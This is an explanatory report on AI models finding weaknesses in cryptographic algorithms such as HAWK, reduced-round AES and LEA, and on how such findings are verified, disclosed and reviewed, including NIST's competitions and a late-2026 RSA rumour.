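Reports from those days conflict because some appeared before the withdrawal and others after it. The Hacker News first wrote on 29 July that NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate, then added the withdrawal in an update later that day. Straznickas and Weis described HAWK as "currently a third-round candidate" in the abstract they submitted to a preprint archive on 3 August, after the withdrawal.

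The designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem. They considered repairs, including doubling HAWK's parameters, which was the simplest, and using lattices with a more complicated structure. They said either would have made HAWK uncompetitive, because its main attraction was efficiency. Straznickas and Weis identify some number systems in which their attack does not work, but moving HAWK to one of them would amount to a new design that reviewers would have to examine from the beginning.

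Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken and that people could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. The team knowingly took a risk to maximize efficiency and, in Ducas's words, "went one step too far" compared with the methods that are now standards.

HAWK had been the only lattice-based candidate, and the remaining eight rely on other kinds of problems. The attack does not work on Falcon, and Anthropic says it does not affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

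### The AES result

One step of AES replaces each byte using a fixed table whose entries follow an algebraic rule. The model used that rule to design a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint stays the same whatever the value of one unknown key byte, so the attacker no longer has to try all 256 values of that byte at this stage.

Removing a guess with 256 possible values saves a factor of 2^8, or eight bits. The new fingerprint takes more work to compute, which uses up some of the saving, but the model found other optimisations that win it back and more. The overall speed-up is between 200 and 800 times, depending on how one counts the work. In bits, that is

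log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 and log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6,

or about 8 to 10 bits. The cost falls from 2^99 operations to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4.

The attack still needs 2^105 chosen blocks of data. Aumasson's machine would take about 200 years to do the old attack's calculations and between three months and a year to do the new one's. But if the victim encrypted blocks as fast as that machine tests keys, producing the data would take about 13,000 years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that because the data remain the bottleneck, the attack's overall complexity "has not improved".

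An attacker can use more memory to reduce the data needed, so Nasr and Carlini also worked out a version of the attack that minimizes the largest of its data, time and memory requirements. The largest requirement was 2^99 for the 2013 attack and is 2^96.3 for the new one, an improvement of 2.7 bits, or about 6.5 times. This is a better guide to how much easier the whole attack has become than the headline improvement of 200 to 800 times.

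Nobody can run an attack of this size, so the speed-up has to be calculated from the attack's parts. Nasr and Carlini timed the main parts of both attacks on the same machine and got a somewhat smaller speed-up, about 360 times over the 2013 attack as published. When they applied their own optimisations to the older attack, the speed-up fell to about 115 times. They then needed weeks to convince themselves that the method was correct.

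Anthropic does not claim any progress against the full ten-round cipher.

### How cryptographers judged the two results

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compared the results the next day on the blog Cryptography Engineering and found them "very different in quality". He considered the HAWK attack very meaningful because it works in practice on the small version of HAWK and because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard. The AES attack sounds more exciting, but he found it "much, much less interesting". It is a modest improvement on work from 2013, and Green was not sure how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. Nasr and Carlini's timings resolve only part of this doubt because they cover only parts of the attack. The practitioner's walkthrough also calls the AES result incremental, but clever.

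Green finds no radically new mathematics in either attack. He is struck that the HAWK attack extends already well-known tools, and he thinks AI excels at this kind of thorough work. Saarinen likewise observes that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients. The attack completes work by Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, and van Gent believes in hindsight that only "one modest step" was missing. Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close. He argues that finding the right direction is the harder part, and that the final step is often easier because researchers know where they want to go. According to Leiden University, a person reached similar results later the same week.

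Something similar happened with AES. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, four academics in China and Singapore submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper also speeds up the 2013 attack by exploiting the algebra behind AES's table, and it presents two other techniques. The four are unlikely to have done all of that in a day, so they had probably been working on it independently. They find it surprising that nobody had examined how useful this algebra could be for such attacks. Progress on seven rounds had therefore stalled at least partly because people had overlooked its usefulness, and not only because the cipher is strong.

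These accounts make the model's ideas look less exceptional. Ducas helped design HAWK, so he has some interest in presenting the final step as small, but the published record supports him. Still, specialists had known since 2025 what kind of symmetry would weaken HAWK and had not found a usable one. A researcher from outside the field then found one with a model in 60 hours. Ling, whose group had tried twice to find a better attack, told colleagues on NIST's mailing list that AI had outpaced them both times and that humans are slower. Ducas and Ling can both be right, because a small step can still take specialists a long time.

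Green also expects symmetric and public-key algorithms to fare differently. Designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately make them messy, so he doubts that extra effort alone will achieve much against them. Public-key algorithms need a tidy mathematical structure, and he thinks too few people have studied those structures for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The July results fit this view. For about the same money, the model cut 42 bits of security from HAWK-512 and at most ten from reduced-round AES. But HAWK was less than four years old, while AES had been a standard since 2001, so HAWK's youth may explain the difference just as well as its structure does.

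## Searching many algorithms at once

After the HAWK and AES results, Anthropic tried the same model on other ciphers and soon found more attacks. Human specialists rarely search this broadly. Few people can analyse a modern cipher, and a serious attempt can take months, so they pick targets that are important or likely to produce a good paper. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* that for decades the best analysts have concentrated on a few famous standards such as AES and SHA-3. They describe many other algorithms, including ciphers for small devices and post-quantum candidates, as "merely under-analyzed".

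CryptanalysisBench includes 183 entries from NIST's competitions. NIST eliminated 108 of them in the first round, and cryptographers had little reason to study those afterward. Fluri and colleagues think some of these algorithms may have practical weaknesses that nobody has looked for, or that newer techniques would now expose. If a specialist needed three months for each, the 108 would take 27 years of work. An agent working on them one at a time, for the benchmark's standard two hours each, would finish in nine days. Until recently most of these algorithms were getting neither kind of study, though the agent's search may be much shallower than the specialist's.

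### What the wider searches found

Anthropic's biggest follow-up result concerns LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. Published attacks had already reached 13 of LEA's 24 rounds, but the best one needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintext blocks of 16 bytes each, which comes to

2^30 × 2^4 = 2^34 bytes,

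or about 17 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap memory stick. The attack gets no further into the cipher than earlier ones did, and the full version still has 11 more rounds. But the earlier attack existed only on paper, and this one actually recovers keys. In July Anthropic was still working out why some keys are harder to recover and how the attack extends to 14 rounds.

The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent-128. Serpent was the runner-up in the competition that produced AES, and the earlier work that Anthropic cites for comparison needs more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. The gains were less than tenfold on the stream cipher Salsa20 and on two hash functions, Poseidon and SHA-1, which compute fingerprints of files as MD5 does. Five algorithms that Anthropic picked itself are too few to show whether the model does best on algorithms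 that people have studied least. The small gain on SHA-1, which specialists have studied intensively, fits that pattern, but the model also made little progress on Poseidon, which is newer than LEA.

The losing candidates are better evidence. In November MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported running an unreleased model on the 142 CryptanalysisBench algorithms with no known practical attack, using the benchmark's own set-up. The models in the July tests had exploited design flaws in the full-strength versions of two of these algorithms. MiniMax names four others that it attacked, two hash functions and two public-key schemes. The attacks take from a fraction of a second to about six seconds. The public-key schemes, LOCKER and ROLLO, are closely related because LOCKER's designers merged it into ROLLO during the competition. MiniMax's model also found more than a dozen unreported bugs in candidates'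 sample code.

Famous algorithms also have parts that few people have studied. Liu and colleagues report thirteen practical results on Keccak and AES, mostly on versions with fewer rounds. One solves a public challenge, open for 15 years, to find two messages with the same fingerprint under six rounds of a smaller version of Keccak. Another finds such a pair in about nine seconds on a laptop, for a hash function built from seven rounds of AES. A hash function of this kind has no secret key, so the attacker can see every step of its computation. The result therefore doesn't help anyone decrypt anything, and it isn't a faster version of Anthropic's seven-round attack.

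### "AI grinding" and the schemes built on hard problems

Researchers also publish many schemes that apply basic cryptographic methods to a particular purpose, such as voting or computing on encrypted data. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) describes a method he developed with the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik for searching these schemes for weaknesses. Agents propose possible weaknesses, test them and refine the ideas that survive, before a person gets involved. For each surviving idea, they return a concrete example of the failure, a comparison case to show that the test distinguishes good cases from bad ones, the code and a record of the runs. A researcher then decides whether the evidence shows a break, a lesser defect or a gap in what the scheme's security claims cover.

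Eight published constructions failed at their designers' stated parameters or did not meet their designers' stated claims. A commitment scheme should work like a sealed envelope, but one of the eight let the sender reveal any message. Another, a voting protocol, failed to protect voters from people who pressure them to prove how they voted. The agents found no attack on three other targets, although Naskrecki says the guarantees for these are narrower than a reader might assume.

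Two kinds of failure kept recurring. Sometimes a public step or the way a scheme encodes its inputs destroyed or exposed a mathematical relation that the scheme needed to hide. In other cases, a security argument or a choice of parameters assumed the wrong distribution for random values. Several schemes failed in both ways.

Naskrecki places each failure "one level above its supporting assumption". A designer usually starts with a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, such as one about lattices, and argues that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the problem. In these cases the problem was still as hard as before, but the argument was flawed, and an attacker could break the scheme without solving the problem. So the failures do not weaken ML-KEM or other schemes that rely on similar problems. They do make it less reassuring that a new scheme is "based on" a well-studied problem.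 HAWK's weakness was more fundamental, because the attack made the underlying problem easier to solve for the lattices that HAWK uses.

Mistakes in security arguments may be common. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) describes asking language models to look for bugs in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, one of the field's main conferences. The models found problems in most of the proofs. A faulty proof removes the stated reason for thinking a scheme secure, though the scheme may still be secure.

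The method also lets more people take part. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik says he has a doctorate in computer science but none in cryptography or mathematics. In August he started examining a scheme for computing on encrypted data that a cryptography journal had published that month, and he found a failure in it the same day. He says ideas are easy to get and the hard part is discarding the bad ones. He later worked with Naskrecki, who he says knows more algebra, so the full results don't show what a newcomer can do alone.

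### Why a list of breaks is not a failure rate

Eight of the 11 targets failed, but that 73% is a reliable estimate of the failure rate among published schemes only if the 11 are a fair sample. People looking for weaknesses naturally choose schemes that look weak. The eight schemes are broken regardless, but the estimated risk to other schemes also depends on how many more targets the researchers tried briefly and dropped. Eight failures would be 8% of 100 targets, or 0.8% of 1,000.

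Aumasson notes that cryptanalysts have spent thousands of hours on the established symmetric designs, most of it "unsuccessful and therefore unpublished". He suggests that the more significant AES result in July may be that Anthropic's model found nothing stronger.

A benchmark avoids part of this problem because its targets are fixed in advance. In July, models exploited two design flaws among 142 algorithms, a rate of 1.4%. This rate can't be applied to cryptography in general. It is too low in that the 142 exclude 49 algorithms that people had already broken, and MiniMax's results show that the July models missed some flaws. But it is probably too high for the algorithms that people rely on, since nearly all of the 142 lost their competitions.

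*AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (冀, 2026) reports that CIRG, a group of 21 cryptographers that appeared in late November, has urged AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems held up, and how much computing and research effort went into each. Companies do sometimes publish reassuring results. Anthropic released four papers on lattices on 30 November, and three of them support the security of lattice-based encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Such results are useful, but they don't provide the record of attempts that CIRG asked for.

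### What a finding costs

Leaving out the failures also makes findings look cheaper than they are. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a team searches 500 algorithms, spends $2,000 on each and finds a real weakness in 2% of them. The search costs

500 × $2,000 = $1,000,000

and produces 500 × 0.02 = 10 weaknesses, so each one costs $100,000. If the team published only the ten successful runs, readers would see a price of $2,000 per weakness, which is too low by a factor of 50.

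A smaller team with $100,000 could search 50 algorithms and would find one weakness on average, but its chance of finding none would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. False alarms also add to the cost. If the larger search produced 40 false reports alongside its 10 real findings, and an expert charged $5,000 to check each of the 50, the cost of each real finding would rise to $125,000.

The cost of a result varies too much for there to be a going rate. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) puts a publishable result at roughly $100,000 and a week of model time, which is what Anthropic's two main successes cost. Liu and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on models for all thirteen of their results, an average of under $77 each. Their figure excludes the computing needed to run the attacks, and most of their targets were shortened hash functions, which give an attacker much more freedom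 than HAWK or AES does.

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* is more convincing about who should worry. It points to proprietary ciphers in industrial and defence products, national algorithms that the main standards bodies never reviewed, and protocols that companies designed for themselves. At $100,000 a search, hardly anyone would bother with a cipher that appears in one line of industrial controllers. At $2,000, both the manufacturer and an attacker could easily afford to check it. Keeping the design secret may slow an attacker, since the agents in CryptanalysisBench worked from source code, but it also keeps out researchers who would have reported a flaw.

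### Independent rediscovery

When searching is easier, two people are also more likely to find the same weakness. Someone else had described a separate attack on HAWK in an anonymous preprint dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic announced its own. Hengyi Luo later came forward as the author on NIST's mailing list and credited the attack to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, working with minimal human guidance.

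Luo's attack takes a different mathematical route and is weaker. For a version of HAWK with size n, it requires solving lattice problems in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, while the attack by Straznickas and Weis needs only n/2 + 1. For HAWK-512 the figures are

(3 × 512 ÷ 4) + 1 = 385 and (512 ÷ 2) + 1 = 257.

Luo's method can use approximate solutions, which are easier to find, so the difference in difficulty is smaller than it looks from these numbers. Anyone who read the preprint would have learned the important part of the secret, that HAWK was weaker than its designers believed, though Anthropic's exact method may have remained private until the announcement.

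In an even closer case, two teams submitted papers with the same new result to a preprint archive 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. The papers were about unclonable encryption, which aims to stop someone who intercepts a message from splitting it into two versions that can both be read later with the key. It relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Both papers prove that an efficient form of this encryption exists, without the extra assumptions that earlier work needed.

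Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. This time he had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on it in two-hour stretches, checking on it and redirecting it in between. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, at two University of California campuses, used the same model inside a system that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan said only two weeks and a day had passed since the idea formed. Both teams used the model to reach the same proof of security, and two teams could presumably use a model to find the same attack.

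This matters for anyone trying to keep a weakness secret while others prepare a fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each team looking at an algorithm has a 5% chance per month of finding the weakness. If one other team is looking, the chance that it hasn't found the weakness after six months is about 74% (0.95^6). With ten teams, the chance that none has found it is about 5% (0.95^60). Models let more teams look, and they may also increase each team's chances.

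The calculation assumes the teams were independent, but the real teams had a lot in common. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at the same institute earlier that month. Just before posting, Ananth realised he had already seen the model's first proposed scheme in work that Anne Broadbent and collaborators had published earlier in the year. Broadbent said that in hindsight it was "an obvious thing to look into".

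Several groups were also trying to break HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles had already published the main lead, and *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed another attack in June, which was flawed. It would have been more surprising if nobody else had been close.

Common leads make the coincidences less remarkable, but a team still can't count on a weakness staying secret. If the team found it by following a public hint with a public model, other people can do the same. Ananth wasn't surprised by the overlap, because "everybody has access to it".

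A secret may last much longer when there is no public hint, or when the model that found the weakness isn't available to others. Two models found the same attack on SpoC, but only because Fluri and colleagues had given it to both. Until then, the flaw had apparently gone unnoticed since the competition. Reports of rediscovery are also a biased sample, because two papers arriving three hours apart make news and an unrepeated finding doesn't. Nobody has a good estimate yet of how often or how soon someone else repeats a finding. But the HAWK case suggests planning for weeks of secrecy, not years, when several groups are already attacking a prominent algorithm.

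## Checking a weakness that a model reports

A team that expects a weakness to stay secret for only a few weeks has only that long to confirm it. Some weaknesses now take longer to check than to find. Anthropic's model took about a week to devise its attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. In July, Anthropic wrote that verification had taken the vast majority of its researchers' time on this work over the previous few months.

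The best check is to run the attack on keys it has not been tested on. A computer-checked proof is the next strongest evidence, followed by experiments on a weakened version of the algorithm. The opinion of experts who have read the argument is the weakest evidence, and any of these checks can miss something.

### Running the attack

To test a key-recovery attack, the checker picks a random key, gives the attack program only what a real attacker would have, and sees whether the program returns a working key. The checker doesn't have to understand the mathematics. Anthropic tested its attack on 13 rounds of LEA this way and became much more confident in the attack as a result.

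The number of trials limits what such a test can show. An attack that works on only 86% of keys has about a 5% chance of recovering 20 random keys out of 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate of about 14%. A successful run also doesn't show why the attack works. Most of the full-strength breaks in CryptanalysisBench exploited bugs in the sample code, so someone who checked only the recovered keys would have blamed designs that may be sound.

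A test also covers only the sizes that are practical to run. Anthropic's attack runs against HAWK-256, but the figures for the two larger versions are calculations. The successful run makes those figures more believable because the same method applies to every size, but HAWK's designers still had to read the argument before accepting it and withdrawing.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel then checks every step. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) traces the history of such checking from the four colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a computer's help in 1976. It concludes that by 2026 people trusted the kernel and had begun to ask whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

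Software cannot fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, according to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026). To compare them, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version too. Eventually a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. This is right, but reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

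In cryptanalysis, the statement to be proved has to include the attack's running time, which is awkward to formalise. In a Lean community (2024) discussion of a quantum algorithm, Frédéric Dupuis guessed that the hardest part might be proving that the algorithm's non-quantum steps run in polynomial time. Models have since made this kind of work much easier, and OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof. But as that theorem illustrates, a correct result about running time may apply only to inputs too large for any computer.

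Many attacks also rely on unproved assumptions about how numbers behave. A proof checker can then confirm only that the attack works if the assumptions are true. The flawed June attack on HAWK relied on four such assumptions, and one was false, so a Lean proof of the rest would not have made the attack work.

### Tests on weakened versions

Saarinen found the false assumption by experimenting on small versions of HAWK. Liu and colleagues build their method around this kind of test. Cryptanalysts have traditionally worked out an attack on paper, where it might need perhaps 2^150 operations, and treated small experiments as an illustration. Liu and colleagues think this approach fails with language models, which routinely miscount how many values an attacker is free to choose, overlook boundary conditions or omit some of the required computation from their estimates. They have the model design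 an attack small enough to run, run it, and only then work up to larger versions.

If a model reports that an attack detects a pattern in a cipher's output, the checker should run the same test on random data as a control. The test should find no pattern there. Without the control, the checker could mistake a bug in the test for a weakness in the cipher.

Liu and colleagues argue that a working attack on the next smaller version makes the theory for larger versions "trustworthy". The evidence from HAWK suggests more caution, because the step that Saarinen tested sometimes succeeded on the toy version, and the problem became clear only at twice the size. A test on a small version can refute a claim, but supporting one takes tests at several sizes, and the trend may still change at larger sizes.

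### Expert reading

Some attacks are too large to run and too messy to formalise, so experts have to check them by reading, which can be quick. In 2024 a researcher named Chen claimed a quantum attack on lattice problems, and reviewers soon found a fatal error in its ninth step (Schneier, 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*). Chen had wrongly believed that a certain function repeated at regular intervals.

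Experts' failure to find an error is reassuring only if they looked hard. Chen's claim threatened algorithms that NIST was about to standardise, so leading cryptographers put aside other work to read it. The faulty security proof for KINDI, a candidate that NIST did not select, apparently went unchallenged until Fluri and colleagues ran a model on the scheme.

### How many checkers

The July attacks show how much the kind of check matters. Finding, developing and verifying the HAWK attack took about 60 hours in all, because the model could build a program that ran it from start to finish. Nobody can run the AES attack, so Nasr and Carlini had to follow the argument themselves. Two people working for about four weeks is

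2 × 4 = 8 person-weeks.

If one such finding arrived every week, checking them all would take eight people working full time. Six people would finish only three findings every four weeks and would be 13 behind after a year. Even eight would fall behind if findings arrived irregularly, since they would have no spare time to catch up after a busy month. Each finding would still take about four weeks to confirm, however many people were working on the others.

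The eight person-weeks figure comes from one case and could easily be wrong for others. Nasr and Carlini are not cryptographers, and Anthropic's several hundred hours of work included learning the subject and writing the paper. The table shows how the answer changes, but all its figures except the eight person-weeks are invented.

| Assumption | Full-time checkers needed |
|---|---|
| One finding a week, at 8 person-weeks each | 8 |
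| Specialists do the same work in a quarter of the time | 2 |
| Three in four findings can be run, and those take half a person-week | 2.4 |
| Four false claims arrive with each real finding, and each takes a person-week to reject | 12 |
| Five findings a week, at 8 person-weeks each | 40 |

The share of findings that someone can run matters a lot, and so does the number of false claims. Rejecting a claim is often quicker than confirming one, because a single error is enough. Saarinen's work on the June attack, for example, took two days. But a checker who hasn't found an error yet can't tell whether the claim is true or has an error further on.

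### The November lattice papers

Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to produce the four lattice papers it published on 30 November 2026. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published an assessment on the day the papers came out. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break and how to tell the people it affects. Its members serve in a personal capacity and include Matthew Green, who had judged the July results, and the lattice specialists Chris Peikert and Daniele Micciancio. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption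 discoveries*, notes that CIRG's website does not explain how the group chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority.

The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices. These lattices consist of blocks with a regular algebraic structure, which makes the cryptography faster and the keys smaller. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the running time in terms of n, the size of each block, and k, the number of blocks. When k is fixed, the time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n.

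ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use blocks of size 256. With the multiple set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives

256^8 = 2^64,

which would be alarming. But the multiple matters enormously, and it grows with the number of blocks. If it were 16, the result would be

256^(16 × 8) = 2^1024.

Under assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Earlier attacks need vastly less work, and even those are far from feasible.

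The new algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding more blocks of the same size. Falcon's blocks are larger, at 512 or 1,024, but Ryan said the advantage appears only at extremely large sizes. He advised people who use these algorithms to do nothing for now, because he considered a mistake in a hurried change the greater risk.

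Anthropic released the papers with a formalisation in Lean, but Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that formal correctness does not show that the checked theorems match every published claim. It links to a file on "departures" in Anthropic's repository. The judgement that deployed systems are safe rests on CIRG's estimate of how much computation the attack needs, not on a formal proof. CIRG's members made that estimate with help from AI models. Even if it were too high by a factor of 2^500, the attack would still be impossible. A better algorithm is the greater concern, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

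CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Outsiders can't check a failed search the way they can check an attack, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of how hard it tried.

Two weeks of private review were enough to establish that nobody needed to act at once, but not to settle what the result means for the standards in the long run, which Ryan expected to take weeks or months. Publication also let other experts correct their first impressions. Before he had seen the paper, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, working mainly from its title, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he wrote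 that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the overhead of extra blocks.

The title had leaked that morning. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the fingerprint. Aaronson asked why Anthropic had not published once the rumours began, given that nobody could use the attack. The question is fair, because by then the rumours described something much worse than the actual attack.

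### The rumour about RSA

In late November, many people came to believe that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers and could break RSA. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) traces the story to a post in which Aaronson said he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important results relevant to cryptanalysis. As Elon Musk and others passed this on, it became a claim about factoring. CIRG's website added to the suspense by listing a "forthcoming" statement with no details. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

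The published research does not support the rumour. Anthropic's lattice papers concern a different problem, and their methods need a quantum computer. Six AI-generated papers from Google deal with factoring, and BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names them as a likely source of the confusion. Charles Guillemet of the company Ledger explained that these papers prove, without the usual unproved assumptions, how long the best existing method takes, but they do not make that method faster. An Anthropic engineer had also used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, far smaller than the 617-digit number in a 2,048-bit RSA key. Claude coordinated the computing and did not discover a new method.

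Nobody has published a break of RSA, and Aaronson wrote that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption. That doesn't prove RSA is safe. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST has not said whether the discoveries US agencies announced in December affect RSA.

### False claims and the load on reviewers

The RSA rumour at least had no paper for anyone to referee. A false claim with 50 pages of plausible mathematics takes up the time of the few people who could be checking real ones. Models make such papers cheap to write. In October, OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts that claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argues that the finite supply of human attention is bound to lose to this kind of output. If each manuscript took as long to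 check as the AES attack, the whole set would need

722 × 8 = 5,776 person-weeks,

or about 111 years of one person's work. Most would surely take less, but they are only one company's output from one release.

DeMillo's deeper objection is that people come to trust mathematics by discussing and understanding it, which unread proofs can't replace. This is a strong point about mathematics as a whole, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to keep using an algorithm, because a program that recovers random keys is reason enough to stop, even if nobody yet understands why it works. Understanding is more important for results like the AES attack, which was checked mostly by following the argument.

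Journals could move some of the work back to authors by asking for evidence that is easy to check, such as a working program or a formal proof. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) gives case studies to support the view that authors can often produce the formal proof with a reasonable amount of effort. Models have since reduced that effort, and Anthropic hopes that automatic formalisation will reduce reviewing work that can take years. Referees would still have to read the theorem and decide whether it supports the claim in the abstract.

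### Models as checkers

Models can also do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues assign separate agents to try to refute each claim and withhold the discoverers' reasoning from them, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument does not sway them. Saarinen has models from different companies check each other's work for a similar reason.

Using several models to check a report helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each miss 20% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, all three would miss only 0.8% of errors (0.2^3). But half of each model's misses might be errors that every model misses, perhaps because they learned the same wrong idea from the same papers. Then about 10% of errors would get past all three, and adding a fourth model would barely help.

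Nobody has published a good measurement of this overlap for cryptanalysis. There is reason to expect some, since the models learn from much the same literature, and two Claude models independently found the same attack on SpoC. Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, but it can't remove mistakes that come from the literature.

A model is more useful as a checker when people can verify what it produces. Liu and colleagues' agents write elaborate attack programs, but an independent checker of about five lines can confirm the result. Lean's kernel can likewise check a proof, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. For an attack like the one on seven-round AES, a model could formalise the algebra and test the parts that are small enough to run. Researchers would still need to check the definitions, the remaining assumptions and the estimate of the attack's total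 complexity.

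## Testing algorithms with AI before they are adopted

HAWK's designers could simply withdraw it after Anthropic's attack, because nobody depended on it yet. If it had already been a standard, companies would have had to replace it in every product that used it. Weaknesses are easiest to deal with when they are found early, and designers, competition reviewers and the owners of older algorithms can all use models to look for them.

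### Before submission

Before designers submit an algorithm, they can change anything about it or quietly drop it. If KINDI's designers had been able to run a model like Mythos 5 on their draft, they could have found the error in their proof before they submitted it.

Models also make it faster to test whether a specification is clear. Saarinen and doctoral students at Monash University used GPT and Claude Opus this year to program three new schemes intended for another NIST project. For each scheme, they wrote a slow, readable version that follows the paper directly and a fast version for real use, then checked that both gave the same outputs. Each scheme took one to two weeks, and Saarinen estimates that the work would have taken five times as long without AI. A mismatch between the two versions can reveal a programming error or an ambiguous passage in the paper, but not a mathematical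 weakness, because both versions would share it.

Outsiders can't tell how hard a team tried to break its own design. NIST already asks designers to describe the attacks they know of. It could also ask which AI models they used to look for new attacks, and for how long.

### During a competition

Once a competition starts, anyone can look for weaknesses, but the designers have less room to respond. In December 2025, NIST's Yi-Kai Liu encouraged people to attack the signature candidates and look for errors in their specifications and security proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). For the third round, NIST's *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026) gave teams until 14 August to submit revised versions, with a short document listing the changes. Anthropic's public announcement came only 17 days before that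 deadline, but its private warning in June gave HAWK's team at least six weeks to look for a repair.

Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counts 104 public findings in the first three days of NGCC, China's competition for new post-quantum algorithms. An AI-assisted search found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second. The five broken designs are more informative than the total, which mixes small programming errors with fatal flaws. Early breaks also happened before AI was any good at finding flaws. Researchers broke several submissions to NIST's first post-quantum competition within weeks of their publication in December 2017.

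### The signature competition after HAWK

NIST opened its current signature competition because nearly all its earlier choices relied on the same kind of mathematics. Of the three signature schemes it had selected, two depend on structured lattices and the third, SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions. The table lists the eight remaining candidates, none of which uses lattices, grouped as on NIST's competition page.

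| Group | Candidates | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Isogenies | SQIsign | Find a secret map between elliptic curves |
| Multivariate equations | UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA | Solve many quadratic equations at once, or find the hidden structure that lets the signer solve them |
| "MPC in the head" | MQOM, SDitH | Solve random quadratic equations (MQOM) or correct errors in a random code (SDitH) |
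| Symmetric | FAEST | Recover a key of a symmetric cipher such as AES |

Four of the eight candidates are UOV and its variations MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, so one discovery could damage half of the field. Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) puts NIST's next standardisation conference in the first half of 2027, which leaves time for several more generations of AI models to examine the candidates.

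NIST has said little about how AI should fit into its reviews. Its competition page, last updated in October, describes no separate procedure for findings from models, which people submit as comments like any others. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's recent results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also called it "both prudent and urgent" to revise its projections in light of the new analytic tools. According to Soghoian, those projections concern how long the older public-key algorithms will remain adequate, and NIST is also reassessing the standards for those algorithms. NIST has not announced any change to how it tests new algorithms.

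### Audits of older and specialised algorithms

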